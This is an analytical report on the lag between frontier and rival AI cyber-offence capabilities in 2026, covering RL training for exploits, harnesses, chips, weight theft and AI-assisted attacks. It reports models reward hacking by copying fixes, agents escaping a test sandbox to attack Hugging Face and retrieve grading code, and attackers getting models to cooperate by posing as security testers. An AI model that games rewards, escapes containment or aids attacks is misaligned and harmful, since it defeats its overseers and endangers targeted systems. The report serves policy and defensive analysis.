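A rival that never queried an American model would still need less time than the leader took, because Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 showed that a language model could write complete exploits for a modern browser. Before that, a company could have spent millions of dollars on cyber training only to find that models were not yet capable of writing such exploits. Afterwards, it could treat a poor result as a fault in its own training and keep going.

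Much of the know-how is also public, and each follower that publishes its methods in detail helps the next one catch up faster. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2. It came out in July, about a month before GLM-5.3. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an earlier Z.ai model, came with code and weights. In October the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi went further, releasing practice tasks, training software and a log of the training run alongside *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), its report on a new family of open-weight models.

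### Practice with automatic marking

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise a task and makes whatever worked more likely next time. It needs an easy and reliable way to tell success from failure, and hacking offers several, such as checking whether a program crashed or whether the model found a hidden string.

In Xiaomi's cyber training, the model gets a program's source code, a runnable copy, and a description of a known flaw. It must find an input that makes the program crash because of that flaw. OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software automatically, supplies tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on. A large program may crash in dozens of other ways, so Xiaomi gives a reward only if the type and place of the crash match the original bug report. Xiaomi chose not to have another language model judge the results, because it can give different verdicts on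 the same input.

The model attempts each task 16 times. Let Rᵢ be 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The advantage of the attempt is

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (average reward of the 16 attempts).

If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has one of −0.25. Leaving out some corrections, training then reduces

L(practice) = −Σ Aᵢ × ln q(oᵢ | task),

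where oᵢ is the text that the model wrote in attempt i and q is the model's probability of writing it. This is almost the loss for learning from a teacher's text. But here the text is the model's own, and the sign of the advantage determines whether training makes it more or less likely.

If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a success rate of p, the chance of getting both successes and failures is 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 99% for a model that succeeds a quarter of the time, 15% for one that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and under 2% for once in a thousand. So a developer cannot use this method to teach a skill that its model never shows, and has to start with easier tasks or with demonstrations.

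In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model with only four billion parameters to turn an ordinary account on a Linux machine into one with full control. A program checked the result by looking for a secret that only the administrator could read. They tested the model ten times on each of 12 scenarios. It succeeded in 40.8% of runs before training, 79.2% after learning to imitate successful runs by a stronger open-weight model, and 93.3% after reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, but each success cost about 83 times as much.

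The small model failed in only one scenario, which used a type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately kept out of its training. It must have failed eight of the ten runs there. Training made the model reliable on new examples of familiar weaknesses but helped much less with an unfamiliar type.

Reinforcement learning is slower on long tasks because some attempts take far longer than others, and a method that compares attempts in groups has to wait for the slowest in each group. Hou and colleagues make only one attempt per task. A second model predicts how likely the attempt is to succeed, and they subtract that prediction from the reward to get the advantage. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, an open-weight model from Alibaba scored 23.0% before training, 27.0% after training with groups and 29.8% after training with single attempts.

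A bigger problem is that models learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. Xiaomi's models downloaded newer versions of a program and copied the fix they were supposed to work out. The company removed leftover solutions from its practice environments, cut off network access, and had an AI agent search for remaining loopholes until it found none. In the final run, confirmed cheating stayed below 2% of attempts. A follower has to do this work too, though it can now start from Xiaomi's list of tricks.

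### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai wrote in its launch post that "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3", as quoted in *GLM-5.3*, a blog post by the technology company noze. Z.ai kept the base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it on a larger and more varied set of tasks.

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's developers could not build enough practice environments themselves, so the company had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, the reward signals too. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used the grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Z.ai also cut the records of long attempts into condensed segments so the model could learn from attempts that would otherwise have been too long to train on.

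Z.ai deliberately included tasks in training that rewarded the model for finding security flaws, so its description of the resulting hacking skill as "emergent" is only partly right. Z.ai seems to have been surprised by how far the skill extended to exploiting those flaws. By its own figures, GLM-5.3 solved 105 ExploitGym tasks with two hours per task, up from 29 for GLM-5.2.

Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning tasks for cybersecurity also required the model only to cause a crash, yet MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 47.9% on ExploitBench, compared with 16.6% for its predecessor. Reinforcement learning does not explain the whole gain, because Xiaomi also gave the new model extra training on agents' work beforehand and combined the skills of several specialised models afterwards. Still, both companies' models got much better at the complete skill without having to be trained on all of it.

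General practice at long programming tasks probably also helped. GLM-5.3's score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of difficult command-line work, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%. Repairing software and breaking it both involve finding out why a program misbehaves, testing a guess and trying again. If so, Chinese developers' models would get better at hacking even if the developers cared only about selling programming tools, and a government would struggle to hold back the models' hacking ability without also holding back their programming ability.

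### How much ability lay unused

CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, and a joint test by CAISI and UK AISI scored it at 24%. Two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai reported 54.4% for a model built on the same base. Differences in counting method explain little of this increase, because the Japanese institute found a similar jump when it ran both models with the same settings.

The obvious interpretation is that the base model already had most of the ability and post-training made it usable. GLM-5.2's failed attempts give some support for this. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often got part of the way through challenges it did not solve, for example by reading memory it should not have reached or by building working pieces of an exploit. Such a model needs to learn how to complete an attack more than it needs new knowledge.

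Reinforcement learning on the scale Xiaomi used can select among things a model already does, but its rewards contain far too little information to teach the model how a browser engine works. Xiaomi used 1,568 tasks in each training step, and 4% of its tasks were about security, which makes about 63 cyber tasks and 1,000 attempts per step. Over the 30 steps in its published timeline, that is some 30,000 attempts. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so all those verdicts would fit into less than four kilobytes, whereas the base model was trained on 30 trillion tokens.

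GLM-5.1 is an earlier example than GLM-5.3. TechBriefly (2026) describes GLM-5.1, released in April, as a post-training refinement of GLM-5, released in February. On the CyberGym leaderboard, GLM-5 scored 43.2% and GLM-5.1 scored 68.7%. Z.ai submitted both results.

GLM-5.3's gain may not all have been hidden ability, for two reasons. First, post-training includes training on another model's outputs, and a transcript carries far more information than a verdict on whether an attempt succeeded. If the American allegations about distillation are right, part of the skill came from another model. Second, the size of the base model matters. MiMo-V2.6-Flash has less than a third of the Pro version's parameters and went through similar training, on which Xiaomi spent about a third as much. The two scored 95% and 94% on Xiaomi's corrected version of CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger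 known flaws, but Flash scored 25% on ExploitBench and Pro scored 48%. A smaller model seems to have less hidden ability for post-training to bring out on the harder steps.

Even so, testing an open-weight model on its release day measures only the capability its developer has drawn out of it so far. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for the Pro model, and if a cyber task cost as much as any other, the cyber part came to about $100,000. An intelligence agency could easily afford that, but it would also need good practice tasks and people who know how to run such training, which are harder to get than the money. An agency with both could have started training GLM-5.2 on 16 June and had a private model as good as GLM-5.3 before anyone outside Z.ai knew such a model was possible.

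American developers' models also have unused ability, and those developers have more computing power to bring it out. Post-training therefore helps a rival reach a given level of skill sooner, but doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the leader.

### Better tools around the same model

A harness can change a model's results without any training. GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench rose more than thirteenfold when Japan's AI Safety Institute corrected three settings. Kang and colleagues got large gains from open-weight models by preventing them from ending their attempts early. Both results cover all 41 flaws in the benchmark.

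The information a model gets through its harness also affects its performance. CyberGym, which has 1,507 tasks, tested OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 in the same harness with four different amounts of information about each flaw. The model succeeded on 3.45% of tasks with the least information and 17.12% with the most, noze reports. An attacker who has already studied the target could get a similar benefit, and testers who gave a model less information would see weaker results.

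Tools can also make a model perform worse. In mathematics tests by Hou and colleagues, Alibaba's model solved 85.0% of the problems in one competition without tools, but only 14.6% with a Python interpreter that it had not learned to use. After training with the interpreter, it solved 97.3%. A poor result from an open-weight model in an unfamiliar harness may therefore reflect a similar lack of training with the tools.

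Xiaomi tried to make its models less dependent on any one harness by training them on several simple ones. It then tested them on software engineering tasks in three harnesses not used in training, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average success rate in these three rose from about 50% to 66%, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar harnesses narrowed. If other developers do the same, attackers will gain less from adjusting the harness, because the models will already work well in most harnesses.

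Followers do not have to build these tools themselves. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 inside Claude Code for its cyber tests, so the ExploitBench score of 54.4% came from a Chinese model working with American software. A leader can keep a model's weights on its own servers, but it is much harder to stop a rival from using a program that customers install on their computers. Better harnesses also raise the leader's scores, so they shorten the lag only where the rival's model had more to gain, which was probably true of GLM-5.3 in its first Japanese test.

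### Chips for training and chips for use

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The gap between individual sites can be even larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

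These figures predict the lag poorly. The computing capacity that the world adds each quarter doubles every nine months. If China's capacity grew at that pace, a sevenfold shortfall would put it nearly three doublings behind, or a little over two years. The measured cyber lag is four to seven months. Part of the difference may be due to Chinese companies renting chips in other countries, which figures for where chips end up do not show. Repeating a result also takes much less computing power than getting it first, because a follower that knows roughly what works can skip many of the leader's failed experiments.

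Post-training is also small compared with training the base model. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning used 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens per step, so 30 steps used about 100 billion, or 0.3% of the 30 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Its share of computing was higher, because the model had to generate the attempts it learned from and other models had to grade some of them. Xiaomi used thousands of chips for the run, which is well within the means of a large Chinese company.

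The base model is the expensive part, but restrictions on American chips may not stop China from training one. According to TechBriefly, Z.ai trained GLM-5, which is about the same size as GLM-5.3, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. If that is right, China can produce a base model good enough for serious cyber training without any Nvidia hardware. Huawei may still be unable to supply every developer who wants to do the same, and its chips may not be enough for the much larger models that American companies may train next.

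Using a model in an operation is a different demand on chips, since it grows with the number of copies at work. The weights of GLM-5.2 take up about 750 gigabytes in the version that CAISI tested, more than five times the memory of one of the Nvidia H200 chips it used. One server with eight such chips can hold the model and serve several agents at once. (The blog post from noze mentions a program that runs GLM-5.2 with only 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the rest from disk, but it is slow.)

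UK AISI reports that a full attempt at its 32-step network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost $460,000, less than a fifth of what Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for its Pro model. A state could afford many times that, so chip supply does little to limit an operation against a few thousand chosen targets.

Chips matter more when the amount of searching decides the outcome. If two states search all widely used software for zero-days, trying each program thousands of times, the one with more chips will find more. At the rate of five percentage points per doubling in UK AISI's example, seven times the computing power would add about 14 points. That is a real advantage but not a monopoly, and it shrinks if the state with more chips uses most of them to serve ordinary customers while the other reserves a good share for its intelligence services.

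A chip shortage affects criminals sooner than states, but it mostly just delays both. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year.

So export controls probably do more to limit how many experiments China can run and how widely it can use its models than to stop it from matching a particular skill. They could lengthen the lag if the next jump in hacking ability depends on a much larger base model. GLM-5.3 shows that Chinese developers already had a large enough base model to match the spring 2026 jump, at least in exploiting known flaws.

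### Stealing the weights

All these routes take months. A rival that stole the weights of a closed model would have the capability as soon as it could run them. Let T be the number of days from the start of the count until a stolen copy is working. If the rival needs I days to develop the capability alone and R + K days to get it through distillation, then

lag = the smallest of I, R + K and T.

If a spy had copied Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day of its restricted release, and taken two weeks to set it up, the lag would have been 56 days, counting from Anthropic's first internal use on 24 February. Counted the same way, the lag to the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights was 185 days. An earlier theft could have cut the lag to a few days. Restricting who may use a model does not slow theft, and it makes theft more valuable because rivals have no other way to use the model.

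The thief would also get the model without its outer filters and could train away its refusals. The thief could read the model's full reasoning and its probabilities for every token, which would make the stolen model ideal for training the thief's own models.

The files are small enough to copy over a network. American developers do not publish the size of their best models, but one as big as GLM-5.2, at 750 gigabytes, would take less than two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a developer limited the data leaving the machines that hold the weights to ten gigabytes a day, copying would take 75 days, and the developer would have far more time to notice. But a company that serves millions of customers has to keep copies in many data centres, and each data centre needs the same protection.

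Recent incidents cast doubt on how well laboratories protect their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test based on ExploitGym and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open-weight models. The independent evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research machines, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

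The agents took grading code, not model weights, which a developer would presumably guard more carefully. They also started inside OpenAI's test systems, whereas a foreign intelligence service would first have to get in. But such a service could combine similar agents with human experts and bribery, and could spend years on the attempt. The incident shows that capable models can get through barriers that a leading laboratory expected to hold, and rivals are only months behind in building such models.

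Stealing one model would close the standing lag only temporarily. The developer would keep building new models, while the stolen one would not improve unless the thief trained it further, so the lag would start growing again right after the theft. To keep the lag near zero, the rival would have to steal each new model or keep hidden access to the developer's systems. It would also need enough chips to run the stolen models, and a new frontier model may need more chips than GLM-5.3 does.

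## What happened after the capability became open

Since late August 2026, anyone with suitable hardware has been able to run GLM-5.3, which writes exploits for known flaws about as well as Claude Mythos Preview did in April. If the American lead had been preventing a wave of serious attacks, some sign of that wave should have appeared by December. Serious attacks using AI did happen in those months, but they are hard to tie to GLM-5.3's release.

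### Exploiting fixes that users do not have yet

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. During this patch gap, an attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw behind it and use the flaw against everyone running the current version. That used to take scarce expertise or access to a restricted model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it alone.

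The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), they gave the model a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day that version came out. They told it to look for fixes that had not shipped and left it to work for up to 48 hours. Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements, so the model had to work out which changes mattered. To succeed, it had to build a web page that, when opened in Firefox, read a file from the user's computer and sent it to the attacker.

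GLM-5.3 managed this against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in computing. Firefox now updates every week, so if the success rate held, an attacker could try to keep a working exploit at all times for around $52,000 a year. But Epoch spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, and a real attacker would have to pay for some of that too.

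To attack the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed not only a published fix but also a second flaw that nobody had published. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw by itself in every attempt. ExploitBench starts from known flaws, so it had not tested whether GLM-5.3 could find new ones in well-defended software. Here it found at least one, but the flaw may have been fairly easy to find, since the model succeeded every time. Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and Epoch expects similar attacks to be harder now.

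The same approach failed against Google's Chrome, at a cost of about another $100,000. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a newer open-weight model might succeed. They also do not say whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the closed model Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox patches. GLM-5.3 succeeded six times out of six, but it could choose the most promising fix from everything Mozilla had published. If Mythos Preview had an independent 8 in 18 chance with each fix, it would succeed with at least one of five fixes 95% of the time. Mythos Preview also built eight complete attacks from 21 patches to the core of Windows, for which no source code is available. Epoch has not tried this with open-weight models,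 so closed models may still have a lead there.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable in April?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the alarm about Mythos Preview had been excessive. GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold, its weights had been public for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that there would have been more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk. In his view, people who warned about open-weight models had made a testable prediction of crippling attacks and were on course to be wrong.

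A run of critical flaws in widely used software followed two weeks later, and people on social media called it Black October. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He now expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

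Lambert found that in April the podcaster Rob Wiblin had predicted something close to a true disaster if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, so some of Lambert's critics were not quite right to reply that nobody in the field ever predicted one. Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such models spreading "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, had expected a flood of zero-days and chaos. Lambert finds this more reasonable, though he thinks the chaos has so far reached only those who run large digital products. Wiblin's prediction is the easiest to test because a disaster would be hard to miss, whereas Anthropic's wording is compatible with almost any outcome.

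Lambert's argument is weakest where it uses what happened in September to infer what would have happened in April. GLM-5.3 arrived 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders had spent those days finding and fixing flaws. A leak in April would have exposed software that still contained all of them. The restriction that Lambert considers unnecessary may therefore partly explain the quiet after GLM-5.3's release. How much it explains depends on how many of the flaws maintainers had fixed by August, and on whether attackers would have bothered to look for them.

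### What PHP2Shell showed

The most alarming disclosure of October was PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. According to The Next Web, security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models. PHP2Shell is good evidence that AI finds important flaws, but it did not come from an open-weight release.

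*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates attackers' first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to 17 October, four days before the fixes, and reports mass activity soon after them. *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. Warnings filled the news and social media, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026).

Yet the feared wave of break-ins did not come that month. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* seems to contradict Arghire, but both can be right if most of the activity was scanning and failed attempts. Security analyst Adrian Sanabria supports that reading. In the second week, he knew of successful attacks on decoy servers but of no actual breaches. As far as he could tell, none of the public exploits worked, because the flaws were very hard to exploit. Two security companies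 had working exploits but kept them private.

By then GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, and everyone in the field was looking at these flaws. Nobody had published a working exploit, which suggests that an open-weight model does not yet turn an ordinary attacker into an expert one. But the evidence is limited, because criminals with a working exploit have good reason to keep it secret. Sanabria points to research suggesting that public samples are a poor guide to what criminals have, and calls the outcome luck that might not last. In December, Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or an overreaction.

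### Attacks in which AI did much of the work

AI agents were attacking governments well before GLM-5.3. In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found.

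Trend Micro, a security company, describes a group that broke into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. An AI agent helped at every stage, from getting in to moving between machines. In some cases the group stole the data it was after.

In July 2026, attackers used up to eight cooperating AI agents against the government of Taiwan. The Israeli company Dream, which discovered the operation, found that in four days the agents mapped 21 government systems, cracked 85 accounts and took 2,500 personnel records (CNN, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, 2026). When defenders blocked one approach, the agents looked up new techniques and tried again. The attack also spread to a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies (Lagonsin, *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, 2026).

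Experts suspect a Chinese connection because documents linked to the hack were in simplified Chinese, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has confirmed one. Taiwan's digital ministry said the affected bodies had successfully "handled" the incident, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

Accounts differ on how autonomous the attack was. The head of Taiwan's network information centre believes it was the first disclosed fully automated attack on a government. The ministry described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents. According to CyberScoop, Dream stressed that building a system like this takes much more work than running a model. Its builders had to adapt it to the task, coordinate the agents and refine how it chose its next move. The accounts are consistent if people built and tuned the system and the agents then ran the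 campaign.

None of these attackers could have downloaded GLM-5.3, because its weights were not yet public. They also had no obvious need for its best skill, because agents can crack 85 accounts by trying passwords quickly and cheaply, without a new exploit. Criminals have used agents the same way. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker whose agents obtained thousands of login credentials in an afternoon.

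In the most serious case, made public on 4 December, hackers linked to China are suspected of breaching the systems of several US agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) attributes the account to US officials who spoke to the New York Times. The hackers used Artex, an AI tool that can automate attacks on many organisations in rapid succession. Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026) adds that officials and specialists mostly see the breaches as a precursor to something worse.

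Artex is the kind of case the warnings were about, but it does little to settle Lambert's question. The officials linked the breaches to a tool, which could run on an open-weight model, a closed one or one that no outsider has seen. A Chinese state group also might not have needed to wait for GLM-5.3's weights. Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

### How much the quiet weeks can prove

When Lambert first made his argument, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about 39 days. Blanco's blog post *GLM-5.3* dates the argument to 6 October and reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by then. Suppose that attackers had used GLM-5.3 in n serious intrusions, and that each had a chance d of someone detecting it, tracing it to the model and publishing the result in that time. If the cases are independent, the chance of hearing nothing is

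P(silence) = (1 − d)ⁿ.

With d at 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 intrusions would be reported. For 200 intrusions, the chance is below 0.01%. The lack of reports was therefore good evidence against a large wave of attacks, the prediction Lambert set out to test, but poor evidence against a couple of dozen careful spying operations.

For an open-weight model, d may well be below 5%. Anthropic detected the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its own service. Dream worked from an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, and Trend Micro from leaked conversations. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines and keeps the records secure gives investigators none of this evidence. They might discover the break-in without learning which model wrote the exploit. Dream's account of the Taiwan system suggests that attackers also need time to set up a new model, so even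 active groups may have achieved little after 39 days.

Another reason for the quiet is that attackers already have easier methods. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen no increase in zero-day use by mid-September. Years-old flaws still work on enough targets, and criminals rarely do more work than they have to. State-backed groups can also choose simple methods that better exploits would do little to improve. Greig (2026), in *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments*, describes a group that approached AI policy experts in July while posing as a former White House official. It invited them to join a fictitious advisory committee and then sent links to a fake login page.

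For such attackers, the date when a rival matches a frontier model at exploits may be the wrong one to track. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds most of the criminal economy back. He expects more disruption from agents that help throughout an operation, with one person supervising several at once. GLM-5.2 could not write a complete exploit for Chrome's JavaScript engine, but Sanabria reports that it occasionally took full control of a simulated Windows network in a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen. On Saxe's view, the harm from open-weight models would grow gradually from GLM-5.2 or earlier, with no jump when GLM-5.3 came out.

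In April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would exploit more known but unpatched flaws. Sanabria's observations fit this prediction, but attackers also relied on old flaws before AI, and he gives no count that would show an increase.

### Attackers with no lag to wait out

An attacker can use a public closed model on the day it goes on sale if they can get it to cooperate. The group in Anthropic's 2025 report got a model to cooperate by pretending to do legitimate security testing, and the builders of the Taiwan system made a similar claim to their model.

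SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing victims' source code, exploit scripts and the Chinese operators' logs. The operators had used Claude Code and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rework exploits, think of ways around defences and create phishing pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan and also attacked companies in Taiwan and financial firms on several continents.

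Claude Code can also run other companies' models, as Z.ai's tests with GLM-5.3 show, so its presence on a server does not prove that the operators used Claude. If they did, they were combining an American service with a Chinese open-weight model, and the lag between the two hardly mattered to them because they could send each task to whichever model was better at it or less likely to refuse.

This route has two drawbacks for attackers. The developer can close their accounts, as Anthropic did in 2025, and it can block the most dangerous skills. Anyone who wanted Mythos Preview's exploit-writing ability in a generally available Claude model had to wait 63 days for Claude Fable 5, and then get past its filters. GLM-5.3's weights may have been the first easy way for many people to get that ability. For less closely guarded work, such as writing phishing pages or sorting stolen data, there was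 effectively no lag.

Open-weight models are also becoming available as services. The show notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert's (2026) podcast with Florian Brand, list two companies that sell access to models with their refusals removed. A small gang without its own servers can rent such a model, but it has to trust the company with its requests.

### What defenders did with the head start

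Mozilla, among other organisations, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own software. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a flaw in how Firefox handles very long tables. Fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, had missed it for years. Several other flaws would have let an attacker escape from the browser's protective sandbox. Such flaws are hard to find by fuzzing, and Mozilla found that AI analysis covered them much more thoroughly.

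That work removed real flaws from Firefox, but GLM-5.3 still broke six releases of it in September and October. At least five months with a restricted model had not removed a flaw that an open-weight model then found in every attempt. The head start may only have made attacks harder and more expensive. It may have changed much less for ordinary software, where nobody did comparable work.

Finding flaws faster also means more fixes to write and ship. Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and expects it to take a long time to level off. He notes a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders are under strain, and takes the strain as a sign that the system is working, though it could equally mean that responders are near their limit.

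Every published fix also gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs. KIberblick mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose security fix drew a scan within ten minutes of going online. Epoch recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Private code may not stay safe for long either, because AI models are getting better at reconstructing source code from finished programs.

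A July article in Lawfare argued more broadly that keeping dangerous models away from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, and that governments should put less effort into export bans and more into securing government and private systems. The Firefox results support the advice on securing systems more clearly than the advice on export bans. Delay did help Mozilla, but only because Mozilla could find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes within days or weeks.

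Many products receive updates slowly. Epoch is especially worried about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months to arrive. An attacker who needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit has at most five days to use it on a product that updates every week, but nearly three months on one that updates every three months.

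## From a capability lag to months of exclusive advantage

The lags measured so far run from one model release to another. A state that hopes to use a lead over its rival needs two other dates: the day its own operators can use the new capability against a real target, and the day the rival's government has that capability too. The time between them is the exclusive window. Getting from a published lag to this window means correcting for what both sides keep private and for the time that an operation takes to prepare:

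exclusive window = public lag + leader's private lead − rival's private lead − time to operations.

The public lag runs from the release of the leader's model to the release of the first rival model that matches it. A private lead is the time between a model's first use inside the company and its release. The formula assumes that each government can use its companies' models from the first day of internal use, so any delay in handing over the leader's model counts as time to operations. If the result is zero or negative, the rival has the capability by the time the leader can use it.

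The first of these two periods, the private lead, has to end on the day the second, the public lag, begins. If that day is Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the private lead was 42 days and the public lag to GLM-5.3's weights was 143 days. If it is the public release of Claude Fable 5 in June, they were 105 and 80 days. Both pairs add up to 185 days, but adding the larger number from each pair would give 248 days, because it would count the nine weeks between the two releases twice.

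### Models that American companies keep to themselves

Six weeks of private use is short compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in August 2022 and released seven months later. Companies also build models they do not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for programming, agent work and producing data. It was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to sell, so an unreleased model is not always one it considers too dangerous.

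*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's risk report, gives Model 2's score as 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the older Mythos Preview. The test does not measure hacking, and it is either noisy or rather specialised, since Mythos Preview outscored the newer Mythos 5. Anthropic's report covered events up to 15 July, and Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. If Fable 5.1 was as good as Model 2, Anthropic's private lead was at least 48 days, close to the figure for Mythos Preview.

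By November the lead may have been larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, with rapid advances in cybersecurity and other fields, and that some people want to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources gave no dates or scores, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate the lead in months. People who fear a model also have some reason to stress its power. But the claim does not depend only on their word, because an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

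The same sources say that these models are difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in tests. An intelligence agency would struggle to use such a model in an operation that has to stay hidden and affect only the chosen target. A larger private lead could therefore come with a longer delay before the model can be used in operations, which would offset part of the advantage.

Companies also have a commercial reason not to delay a release. They recover much of a model's training cost in the few months when it is among the best on sale, and every week of delay shortens that period. They can avoid this delay by selling most of a model's abilities and holding back the most dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that OpenAI planned to release it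 broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The private lead in those abilities would then continue after the launch.

A company's private lead doesn't automatically extend to its government, either. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on defensive terms, so an agency that wanted to use it for attacks would have needed a separate agreement before it could benefit from the company's lead.

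### What rivals hold back

Outsiders can only estimate upper and lower limits for Chinese companies' private leads. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least 14 days before the planned release of its weights, and probably no more than 73, based on when GLM-5.2 was released.

A follower usually has less reason than a leader to delay a release, because it wins customers and attention by showing that it has caught up. That could change as models become more dangerous. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of hacking skills from the public Kimi K3.1 Pro may be early signs of this change.

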